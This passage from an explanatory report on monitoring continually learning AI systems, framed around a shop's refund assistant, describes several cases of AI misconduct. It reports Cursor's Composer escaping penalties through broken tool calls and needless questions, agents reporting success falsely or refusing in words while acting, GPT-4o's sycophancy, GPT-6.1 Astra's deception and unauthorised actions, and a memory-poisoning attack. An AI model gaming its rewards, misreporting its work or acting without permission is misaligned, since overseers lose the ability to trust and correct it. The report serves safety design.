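Barez also suggests separating stable components, which would hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones that learn. Existing methods don't achieve this inside a language model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the added weights affect the same answers, so a refusal can disappear even though every weight that produced it is still there. Engineers can more easily keep a fixed component outside the model. In shielding, a separate component blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that such methods need a mathematical description of the task and do not transfer cleanly to general-purpose systems. The objection matters less for the shop's payment program, which is a simple shield, because the shop can describe its refund rule exactly.

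Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose "gated adaptation", which would stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which testers can predict its behaviour. If simulated months had predicted the refund assistant's behaviour well for 30 nights but not for 60, it would stop learning after 30 nights until the shop retested it. Nobody has yet shown how to determine this period for a general-purpose system.

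They also propose "circuit-breakers", which would pause or undo learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or heading towards behaviour that testers have not explored. This too is only a proposal, and it needs a monitor that can detect those conditions. A shop can build a cruder version now by stopping the nightly training when a simple count gets too high. The current version can keep answering customers while learning is paused, but it will still have anything bad it has already learned, so the shop may also need to roll back.

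### The refund assistant's limits

The shop could combine the limits that it is able to enforce today in a single table. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Condition | Threshold | How the shop measures it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and order | Logged-in customers and their own orders only | Login system and order database | The assistant never receives the request |
| Time since purchase | 60 days | Payment program reads the date from the order database | The program blocks the refund and sends the case to staff |
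| Amount | $200 per order, including earlier refunds | Payment program adds up refunds for the order | The program blocks the refund and sends the case to staff |
| Total refunds by the assistant | $10,000 a day | Payment program keeps a running total | Staff decide all further requests that day |
| Subject of replies | No off-topic reply in 300 each week | Clerks read a random sample | Learning stops and the manager reviews the replies |
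| Training data | Corrections to wording; "pass to staff" as the answer to every request outside the rule | A script compares each record with the order database | The script removes the record |
| Pace of learning | One update a night, and 30 nights between full reviews | Update log | Learning stops and the current version stays in service |
| Size of change | At most 2% of answers in any class of request differ from the released version's | Both versions answer the same new test cases | The current version stays in service |
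| Wrong refunds in testing | None in the number of tests that the lifetime budget requires | Nightly approval test | The current version stays in service |
| Refunds blocked by the payment program | At most one a week | Payment program's log | Learning stops and the shop restores an earlier approved version |
| Requests within the rule passed to staff | At most 10% a week | A script compares staff cases with the rule | Learning stops and the manager reviews the cases |

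The limit on blocked refunds allows for chance. Suppose the shop gets 100 requests a week that are outside its rule. An assistant that wrongly tries to grant one in 1,000 of these, the highest rate the shop accepts, would have at least one refund blocked about every ten weeks, but two or more in one week only about once in four years. The drifted assistant, which tries to grant every request that is up to ten days late, would have about 23 refunds blocked a week and probably exceed the limit on the first day.

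The last row is necessary because an assistant that passed every request to staff would meet all the other limits. The rate of off-topic replies is the least certain measurement in the table, because a sample of 300 replies with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

### The cost of tight limits

Limits like these may leave little for the assistant to learn. Staff approve most requests that are only a few days late, and an assistant that could recognise those cases would save customers a wait and clerks some work. Under the table's limits it will never recognise them, because the shop has removed the examples it would learn this from. Experiments have found similar drawbacks. The strict filter on Kongsilp's agent eventually left it with too few reliable examples. SafeEvolve made OpenClaw less useful, though checking that edited skills still worked avoided most of that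 loss.

Developers can reply that a limit need not be permanent. The shop could give the assistant the courier's records and let it propose decisions on late requests while clerks still make the decisions. If its proposals matched the clerks' decisions over several months, the shop could change the written rule to allow refunds until day 70 when the records show a late delivery, perhaps only up to $50 at first. The assistant would gain from the clerks' experience, but a person would decide to widen the rule, and the payment program would enforce the new rule.

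Such a trial matters because a system that stays within its boundary produces no evidence about what it would do outside it. Waymo gets that evidence by testing with a specialist behind the wheel, and the shop would get it from proposals that a clerk must approve before anyone acts on them, but neither source covers every situation. Waymo's employees took driverless freeway rides in Los Angeles for more than nine months before the public could, and the company's cars still drove into construction zones in Arizona and California the following spring. A shop that tested its new rule in an ordinary summer might learn nothing about how the rule works during a courier strike, so before widening the rule, it should decide what would make it return to 60 days.

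## How monitoring checks a system that is still learning

The shop has to measure the refund assistant against every limit in its table while the assistant is in service. A runtime monitor is a check that runs during operation and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. Some monitors are simple, such as a program that adds up the day's refunds. Others depend on a judgement about each case, such as whether a refund was right, and the shop can't pay a person to judge every case.

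*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and articles on the subject. The correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so developers commonly watch for changes in its inputs or outputs as a sign of errors. This is risky when the system is still learning, because it can start making mistakes while customers keep sending the same kinds of request.

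### Is the use within bounds?

A developer can have a learned classifier sort each request by topic and reject whatever fits no permitted topic, but it is difficult to get a model to reject anything. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, gave four language models documents that belonged to none of 16 categories. Two models rejected between 37% and 64% of them, depending on the prompt, while the other two rejected only 3% to 20% and filed the rest under a wrong category. The audit did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did fit, so the higher figures may partly reflect a general tendency to reject documents.

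A developer can also monitor for unfamiliar inputs by collecting only permitted requests, measuring what is typical of them, and flagging any request that differs too much. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, looked for such differences inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often name, and recorded which features usually follow which from layer to layer. They compared this with an existing method that measures how much more probable a text becomes under a copy of the model trained on permitted texts. The table gives the share of permitted texts that each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the texts that weren't permitted.

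| Permitted texts, and texts to catch | Internal features, small model | Internal features, large model | Existing method, small model | Existing method, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentences from film reviews | 11% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Newsgroup posts; full film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Commands about music, books and films; commands about weather and restaurants | 15% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
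| 150 specific kinds of request; requests of any other kind | 83% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

The existing method almost solves the problem when the topics are very different. A shop's problem looks more like the last row, where even the best result involves flagging about half of all legitimate requests. Some of these errors have no clean solution. When Shaheen and Mendelson trained their detector on business news and tested it on technology news, the articles it missed were mostly about technology companies' earnings.

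A detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold with labelled examples. Suppose the shop wants to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations and has 99 known harmless ones. The rule allows a threshold that flags k of them as long as (k + 1)/(99 + 1) is at most 0.05, so it may flag four. The 1 added to each count accounts for the next, unseen conversation.

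This limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects much. The monitors detected nearly all the harmful text when they used a classifier trained for that kind of text. When they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations where people had tried to make a model misbehave, they detected less than 80% of successful attacks. The false-alarm limit holds only while new conversations resemble the labelled ones, so the shop would need new labelled examples after a change in its products or customers.

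Routine software messages can cause false alarms too. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents in production, wrongly flagged notifications from the agent's own software because they contained technical words similar to those in suspicious requests. Skipping those notifications cut false alerts by an estimated 80%.

The shop should keep whichever detector it chooses out of the nightly training, or the detector's baseline for normal requests may drift along with the assistant. Even a perfect detector would miss the problem with late refunds, because a request on day 66 about a kettle that arrived late is an ordinary use of the assistant.

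### Are the actions within bounds?

An action log records each action a system took, along with the time, the version in service, the tool used, the values supplied and the result. The system's written replies are a poor substitute because they may not match its actions. In tests described in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), several models refused a malicious request in writing and then began carrying it out, often with a harmless-looking step such as inspecting files. The software did not end the task when a model wrote a refusal.

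Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tried to detect such reports in a customer-service simulation from their wording alone. When the detector flagged 10% of conversations, half the flags were false alarms. For high-stakes uses, the paper therefore suggests comparing the agent's claims with the state of the system. In the shop's case, this means a nightly script that checks every refund the assistant said it had granted against the payment records, and every payment against the assistant's log.

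A script can't check whether a customer's story about a broken kettle was believable, so the shop needs an audit in which clerks re-decide a random sample of finished cases, preferably without seeing the assistant's decisions. If 2% of the assistant's decisions are wrong and clerks audit 20 a day, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake within a week. The sample has to include refunds that nobody complained about, since customers who receive money by mistake rarely report it.

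#### Records of what was learned

Action logs and audits can show that something went wrong, but not which update caused it. To find the cause, a developer needs a record of each update, including the examples it used, where they came from and the version it produced. If the shop saves every nightly version, it can find the night a fault first appeared by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Nine tests are enough for a year of versions, provided the fault appeared once and stayed. The shop can then read that night's training examples, though a fault that built up gradually may not be traceable to a single night.

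When an agent stores memories, a developer can test directly which one caused a harmful action. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before paying for a flight. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, while another looks suspicious but is harmless. To find the memory responsible, they return the agent to the moment before it pays, neutralise one memory, let it finish the task and compare the outcome. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the theft.

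Testing five memories takes five replays, each of which repeats all the later steps, and this is too slow while a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and use the results to train a model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. The estimate is quick, but it predicts cause instead of testing it. A shop investigating one wrong refund has time for the full replay.

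### Is behaviour still as tested?

A fixed probe is a test question that a developer asks repeatedly to see whether the answer changes. Asking the released version and tonight's version the same questions ensures that neither gets an easier set. If an update has changed the assistant's decision on 5% of late requests, 60 varied probes about late requests have a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer. The shop can run the probes in minutes, alongside the larger test of new cases that it uses to decide whether to approve the update.

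Like other test cases, probes must stay out of the training data. In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez warns that a system that learns from repeated evaluation may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Barez reports no measurements, but the precaution takes little work. The shop can put the probes to a copy of the assistant that cannot write to the training set or to any memory, and delete the copy afterwards. It should also search the training set for near-copies of the probes, because a real customer may ask almost the same thing. A second set of equally hard probes, used only once every few months, helps to reveal a leak. If the assistant does much better on the familiar probes than on the second set, it has probably learned the answers.

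The audited cases can show how often the assistant is wrong with this month's customers, which the probes can't do because their questions stay the same while the customers change. Audited cases arrive a few at a time, so the shop needs a way to decide when a run of mistakes is more than bad luck.

### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two estimates. One is the error rate before release, R₀. The other is the running error, the average error rate from release until now, which they write as a mean over the first t cases. Neither is known exactly, so they calculate an upper bound U₀ for the error before release and a lower bound Lₜ for the running error. The alarm sounds when

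Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. Suppose the assistant made 10 mistakes in 1,000 release tests. Its measured error rate is 1%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.7%. With a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the shop can be confident that the running error is above 2%.

The proof that false alarms are rare takes one line. If the running error has never exceeded R₀ + ε, and both bounds are correct, then

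Lₜ ≤ running error ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε,

and the alarm stays silent. A false alarm therefore requires at least one incorrect bound. If each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10%.

The word "ever" depends on a special kind of lower bound. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time the shop calculates it. If the shop recalculates it after every case, these chances add up, as they do for nightly approval tests, until a false alarm is almost certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound that has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however often the shop recalculates it.

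*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents the mathematics behind such bounds as a bet. A gambler might start with $1 and, before each audited case, stake 3% of the money on the assistant being wrong, at odds of 49 to 1. Those odds are fair if the error rate is exactly 2% and unfavourable if it is lower. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible when the odds are fair or unfavourable. This limit covers the whole game, so the shop can check the gambler's money after every case. If the error rate is really 5%, the money typically grows by about 1.6% per case and passes $20 after about 184 cases.

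The method ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They set the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically was consistently harmful enough to set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. A monitor that checked only for unusual images could have raised needless alarms about the others.

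#### How good days hide a bad week

A running average is slow to reflect a recent change. Suppose the assistant has been wrong 1% of the time for 300 days and then, after a bad update, is wrong 5% of the time. After k more days, the average is

(300 × 1% + k × 5%) / (300 + k).

This reaches 2% only when k is 100. The shop would have five times as many mistakes as before for more than three months before the running error reached the alarm line, and the lower bound would cross it even later.

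Podkopaev and Ramdas point to an older remedy from statistics, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any test does. A test that began on the day of the bad update includes no earlier good results to offset the bad ones. However, running so many tests weakens the guarantee against false alarms. One will eventually occur, and the theory shows only that the average wait for it is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the chance of a false alarm allowed for each test.

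If clerks audit ten cases a day and the gambler's stake stays at 3%, the original dollar shrinks to almost nothing during the 300 good days and would then take about 408 days at a 5% error rate to reach $20. If instead a new gambler with $1 starts at every case, a target of $20 guarantees an average of only 20 cases between false alarms. Raising the target to $1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases, or 100 days, and the clerks still detect the bad update after about 42 days.

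Timans and colleagues test whether the current error rate, rather than the average since release, is too high, and they adjust the size of their test's bets to the data seen so far. They still find that changes later in a system's life take longer to detect. Using only a window of recent cases shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely, because a small number of cases can be misleading. The shop has to decide whether late detection or a false alarm would do more harm.

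### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

The monitor described so far follows one fixed model while its surroundings change. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that update themselves as new inputs arrive. The baseline is still the error rate of the released model, but the running error now averages the mistakes of whichever version was in service at each step. The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms stay the same. Each version must be scored on a case before it learns from that case. The shop can therefore add its audited cases to the training set after the clerks have counted them, but it can never add its fixed probes.

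The models in these experiments adapt without anybody telling them the right answers, so the monitor has to do without them too. It uses the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to its preferred answer. On labelled data from before release, the developer finds the level of uncertainty that best separates wrong answers from right ones, and repeats this for each new version on the same data. In its simplest form, the calculation is

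error rate now ≥ share of uncertain answers now − share of answers at release that were uncertain but right.

Suppose 6% of the assistant's decisions at release were uncertain but right. If 15% of its decisions are now uncertain, the monitor subtracts the 6% and reports that at least 9% of all decisions are wrong.

This conclusion assumes that the share of answers that are uncertain but right has grown since release by no more than the current share that are confident but wrong. If an update makes the model uncertain about cases it still gets right, the monitor may raise a false alarm. Checking the assumption requires correct labels, which the developer lacks. Schirmer and colleagues found that it held in nearly all of their experiments, apart from small violations early in some runs.

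The researchers tested image classifiers with four adaptation methods and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. When heavy noise covered the images, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps with every method. It did not sound on clean images or on satellite photographs from later years, where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. In another experiment, the researchers made a model adapt so fast that it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the failed model's own uncertainty. With methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal, and the alarm failed under severe changes. A measure based on how far an image lies from the model's typical example of each class worked better.

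These results may not carry over to the refund assistant. It drifts because it is trained on data that treat granting late refunds as correct, so it will probably become more confident as it gets worse. The assumption would still hold, but the estimate would be far too low to trigger an alarm. A separate checker also detects a language model's errors better than the model's own uncertainty does. In the 2026 experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, a separate checking model detected over 90% of a small language model's wrong solutions to maths problems, while the model's own word probabilities detected about half. Both methods wrongly flagged about 30% of correct solutions.

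#### A few correct answers go a long way

The shop has some correct answers from its audits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many guesses from another model, and uses the true labels to correct the guesses. Suppose a checking model estimates that 3% of all the assistant's decisions are wrong. On the audited decisions, it estimates 4%, but clerks find 5%. Adding the missed 1 percentage point to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4% for all decisions. With this correction, the limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the checking model is, though an inaccurate one makes the alarm slower.

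In an image experiment with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined and label-only monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger checking model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model.

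The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in these experiments, so a stricter limit would mean longer delays before an alarm. A few decisions by clerks each day are still more useful to the shop than any amount of unlabelled traffic, because the shop then doesn't have to rely on the assumption about confident mistakes.

### Forecasts and internal checks

All of these monitors react to past errors. A monitor that predicted drift could stop the learning sooner, and the circuit-breakers that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would need one. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a forecasting monitor for single tasks. It tracks how sensitive the data an agent has read are, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these factors to assign one of five risk levels, and uses earlier runs to estimate the chance that the agent will commit a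 violation within the next few steps.

On 72 test runs in a simulated environment, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. But the type of task may explain most of the monitor's success. Across all 357 runs in the study, agents broke the rules in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of technical ones. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs, about the same as the monitor's results. The experiment also covers only an agent's next few steps, not how a system will behave after another month of learning.

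Longer forecasts are still mostly theoretical. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that predicts a system's next interactions, measures how far the actual interactions differ from the prediction, and traces persistent differences to the data, the hardware or the model. They prove several guarantees under stated assumptions and work through an example, but they do not test the monitor on a deployed product. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) likewise presents predictive monitoring of language models as future work.

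Another idea, suggested by Barez, is to find the internal features that produce refusals and check after every batch of updates that they still work. A developer could check a few dozen features far more often than thousands of answers, and might see damage before it affects behaviour. But Barez acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that nobody has mature tools for tracking a mechanism as a model learns. The available evidence is discouraging, because the refusal pattern that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured did not show which of their models was safer. For now, a developer should treat a change in such a pattern as a reason to run more probes, but should not take an unchanged pattern as proof of safety.

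### The cost of watching every user's model

The shop can afford to monitor one central model. If it gave each of its 40,000 customers a separate learning model, running 60 probes on each would produce 2.4 million answers a night. A computer could produce and score them, but this would cost more. Auditing the models would be harder because few customers will ever request 184 refunds, which is about how many checked cases the gambler needed to notice that a model was wrong 5% of the time.

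The number of false alarms also grows with the number of models. With a 5% chance for each model, the shop could expect up to 2,000 false alarms even if every model were fine. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across all the models at 5%, it would have to raise the gambler's target from $20 to $800,000, and detecting a bad model would then take about 835 cases.

The shop can pool the audits from all customers to measure how often its models are wrong overall, but this can hide a few models that are always wrong. If 40 of the 40,000 models were always wrong, and their customers were as active as the rest, the overall error rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Even if the shop thoroughly tested 300 random models and found no faults, about 400 of the 40,000 could still be bad. A developer who wants personal models therefore has a strong reason to restrict what each one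 can learn, for example to a customer's preferred language and tone, and to leave decisions about money to a shared model.

### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm is useful only if somebody can still act on the problem. The shop can roll the assistant back to an earlier version and may recover some of the money. But as Dhodapkar and Pishori observe, nobody can unsend an email. An agent that sends customers' addresses to a stranger does the damage in one step, so a monitor that needs 184 cases, or even two, to raise an alarm can't prevent it.

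Actions that cannot be undone have to be checked before they happen. A developer can have a fixed program block them, require a person's approval or remove the tool altogether. Sometimes a delay is enough, because it leaves time to cancel the action. If the payment program holds each refund for a day before sending the money, clerks can audit a sample the next morning. If they find a pattern of mistakes, the shop can cancel every refund still waiting. Customers would get their money a day later.

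## What happened in deployed systems that learn from users

Cursor and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained released products on users' reactions. Cursor's models resemble the refund assistant most closely, because new versions can go out several times a day. OpenAI's models changed only when the company released an update, but it also trained some of those updates on users' approval.

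### Cursor Tab

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. It first tried rapid learning on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward, the score that training tries to raise. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

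0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy is to show nothing whenever that chance is below 25%.

The training method needs data from the version it is about to change, and Cursor can get that data only by releasing that version. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jain mentions no test between training and release. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so a fault affecting one request in 1,000 could reach users about 33,000 times before the next version corrected it. This is tolerable for Tab because a programmer loses only a moment looking at a bad suggestion.

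The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming they used the editor equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

### Composer and its two exploits

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

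Each new version has to show no significant regressions in Cursor's tests. These include CursorBench, which Cursor built from requests its own engineers and researchers had made to agents, along with hand-picked solutions. The requests are realistic but come from a narrow sample of users. A new version every five hours adds up to about 1,750 a year. If Cursor compares each version only with its predecessor, regressions too small to detect could accumulate, a problem known as bio-creep. Cursor releases a newly trained Composer every few months, which interrupts this series of versions.

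Cursor also ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a user who kept 80 edits in 100 before would now keep about 82. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to say how much of this is due to chance. None of the three figures measures whether the code is secure or whether the agent did things nobody asked for.

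Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls. An agent reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid one. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty.

The broken calls could arise without intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Training makes whatever preceded a bad reward less likely. On hard tasks it kept reducing the probability of ordinary attempts but not of broken calls, because broken calls never appeared in the data. They would then make up a growing share of the model's output. The refund assistant's data similarly lack the refunds it grants by itself.

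The other exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor has not published the full reward, but Tab's simplified one shows how this can happen. Under it, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average, while a question would earn 0. Asking is sometimes the better choice, but Composer's incentive to ask never reversed, and its rate of edits would have fallen steeply without intervention.

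Cursor noticed the needless questions through monitoring, and its published chart tracks the percentage of responses with edits. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor found the broken calls, and they don't credit the regression tests with finding either exploit. The A/B figure for edits that users keep might even have improved as Composer asked more questions, because Composer was avoiding the edits users were most likely to reject.

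Cursor fixed both problems by changing the training. It now counts broken tool calls as failures, and it adjusted the reward so that the rate of edits stabilised. The second case shows why a shop should count how often its assistant asks a question instead of deciding. The limit on how far answers may differ from the released version's would catch a sudden jump during testing, but a weekly count from the action log takes almost no work and also covers real customers.

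#### Later reports from Cursor

A few weeks after the release of Composer 2, its research lead, Federico Cassano, said that Cursor was still updating the model from live use every few hours and wanted to shorten the interval. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he added that the interval would eventually have to grow again as agents take on longer tasks. Users react later and less often to long tasks, but Jackson and colleagues expect these reactions to be more informative because users judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

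In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described training on simulated tasks and did not mention learning from live use. That training produced exploits too. In one type of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both exploits with AI monitoring agents.

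SpaceX acquired Cursor in August, and the editor became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### GPT-4o and users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

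OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of a sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

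Before release, the update generally did well in tests on fixed datasets and in an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because the trial users liked it.

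The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had been trained on ratings. A model that learns to please people will do well on such a test, whatever else it has learned. Users' approval would have been more informative if OpenAI had used it only as a check and not for training.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the model's sycophancy clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread public reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

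OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems, including deception, could block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first.

This was an ordinary version release, not continual learning. It is still relevant to systems that keep learning, because it shows that the problem Williams, Carroll and colleagues found with approval ratings from simulated users also occurs outside the laboratory. The cause is harder to isolate than in their experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison with only the ratings removed.

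The fixed release also made the repair simpler, because OpenAI could go back to a single earlier version that people had used for weeks. A system updated every five hours would have gone through about 19 versions in the four days between the start of the rollout and the start of the rollback. Each version would have learned from conversations with the one before, and the developer would have had to work out which was the last good one.

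#### A remark about memory

OpenAI reported that what ChatGPT remembered about users had sometimes added to the effects of sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. It gave no figures or examples. One possible explanation is that memory gives the model more to agree with, such as a plan to leave a job that a user has discussed for months.

That is much weaker evidence than Al-Tawaha and colleagues got by asking a system with memory and a copy without it the same questions. A company could make a similar comparison in a live product by switching memory off for a random group of users. Comparing people who turned memory on with people who turned it off would not be enough, because the two groups probably use the assistant for different things.

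### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A harmless case shows how a reward can affect behaviour it was not meant to change. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. To train it, OpenAI rewarded playful answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

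No test had flagged ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included, and OpenAI found that it had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI didn't find the increase alarming, and it traced the cause only after users and staff noticed another increase with GPT-5.4 the following spring.

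ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI reviewed training and found that mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers with those instructions had earned the reward.

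OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and developers then used some of those answers as training examples, which made the words more common still. The loop could continue even after the reward was removed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, telling the model not to mention them.

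These models were also separate releases, but answers from earlier training ended up in later models' data, as a refund assistant's old decisions might. The problem was unusually easy to investigate because a program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers and compare groups of users. An assistant that has become a little too willing to agree, or to grant refunds on day 66, is harder to detect because there is no single word to count.

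### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and Codex, because of test results. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

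OpenAI's researchers found these problems before any customer encountered them. The company plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks and showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up too early. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping an agent within what the user has authorised and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. Composer had the opposite problem because it asked too often. A developer who fixed this by penalising every question could end up with an agent that asks too rarely, so a test set needs some tasks where asking is right and others where it wastes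 the user's time.

The pause between training and release gave OpenAI a chance to stop the release, but it had the same chance with GPT-4o and released the model anyway. By 2026, a bad test result counted for more. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before even OpenAI's staff could use it. In 2025, the deception tests were mainly for tracking progress.

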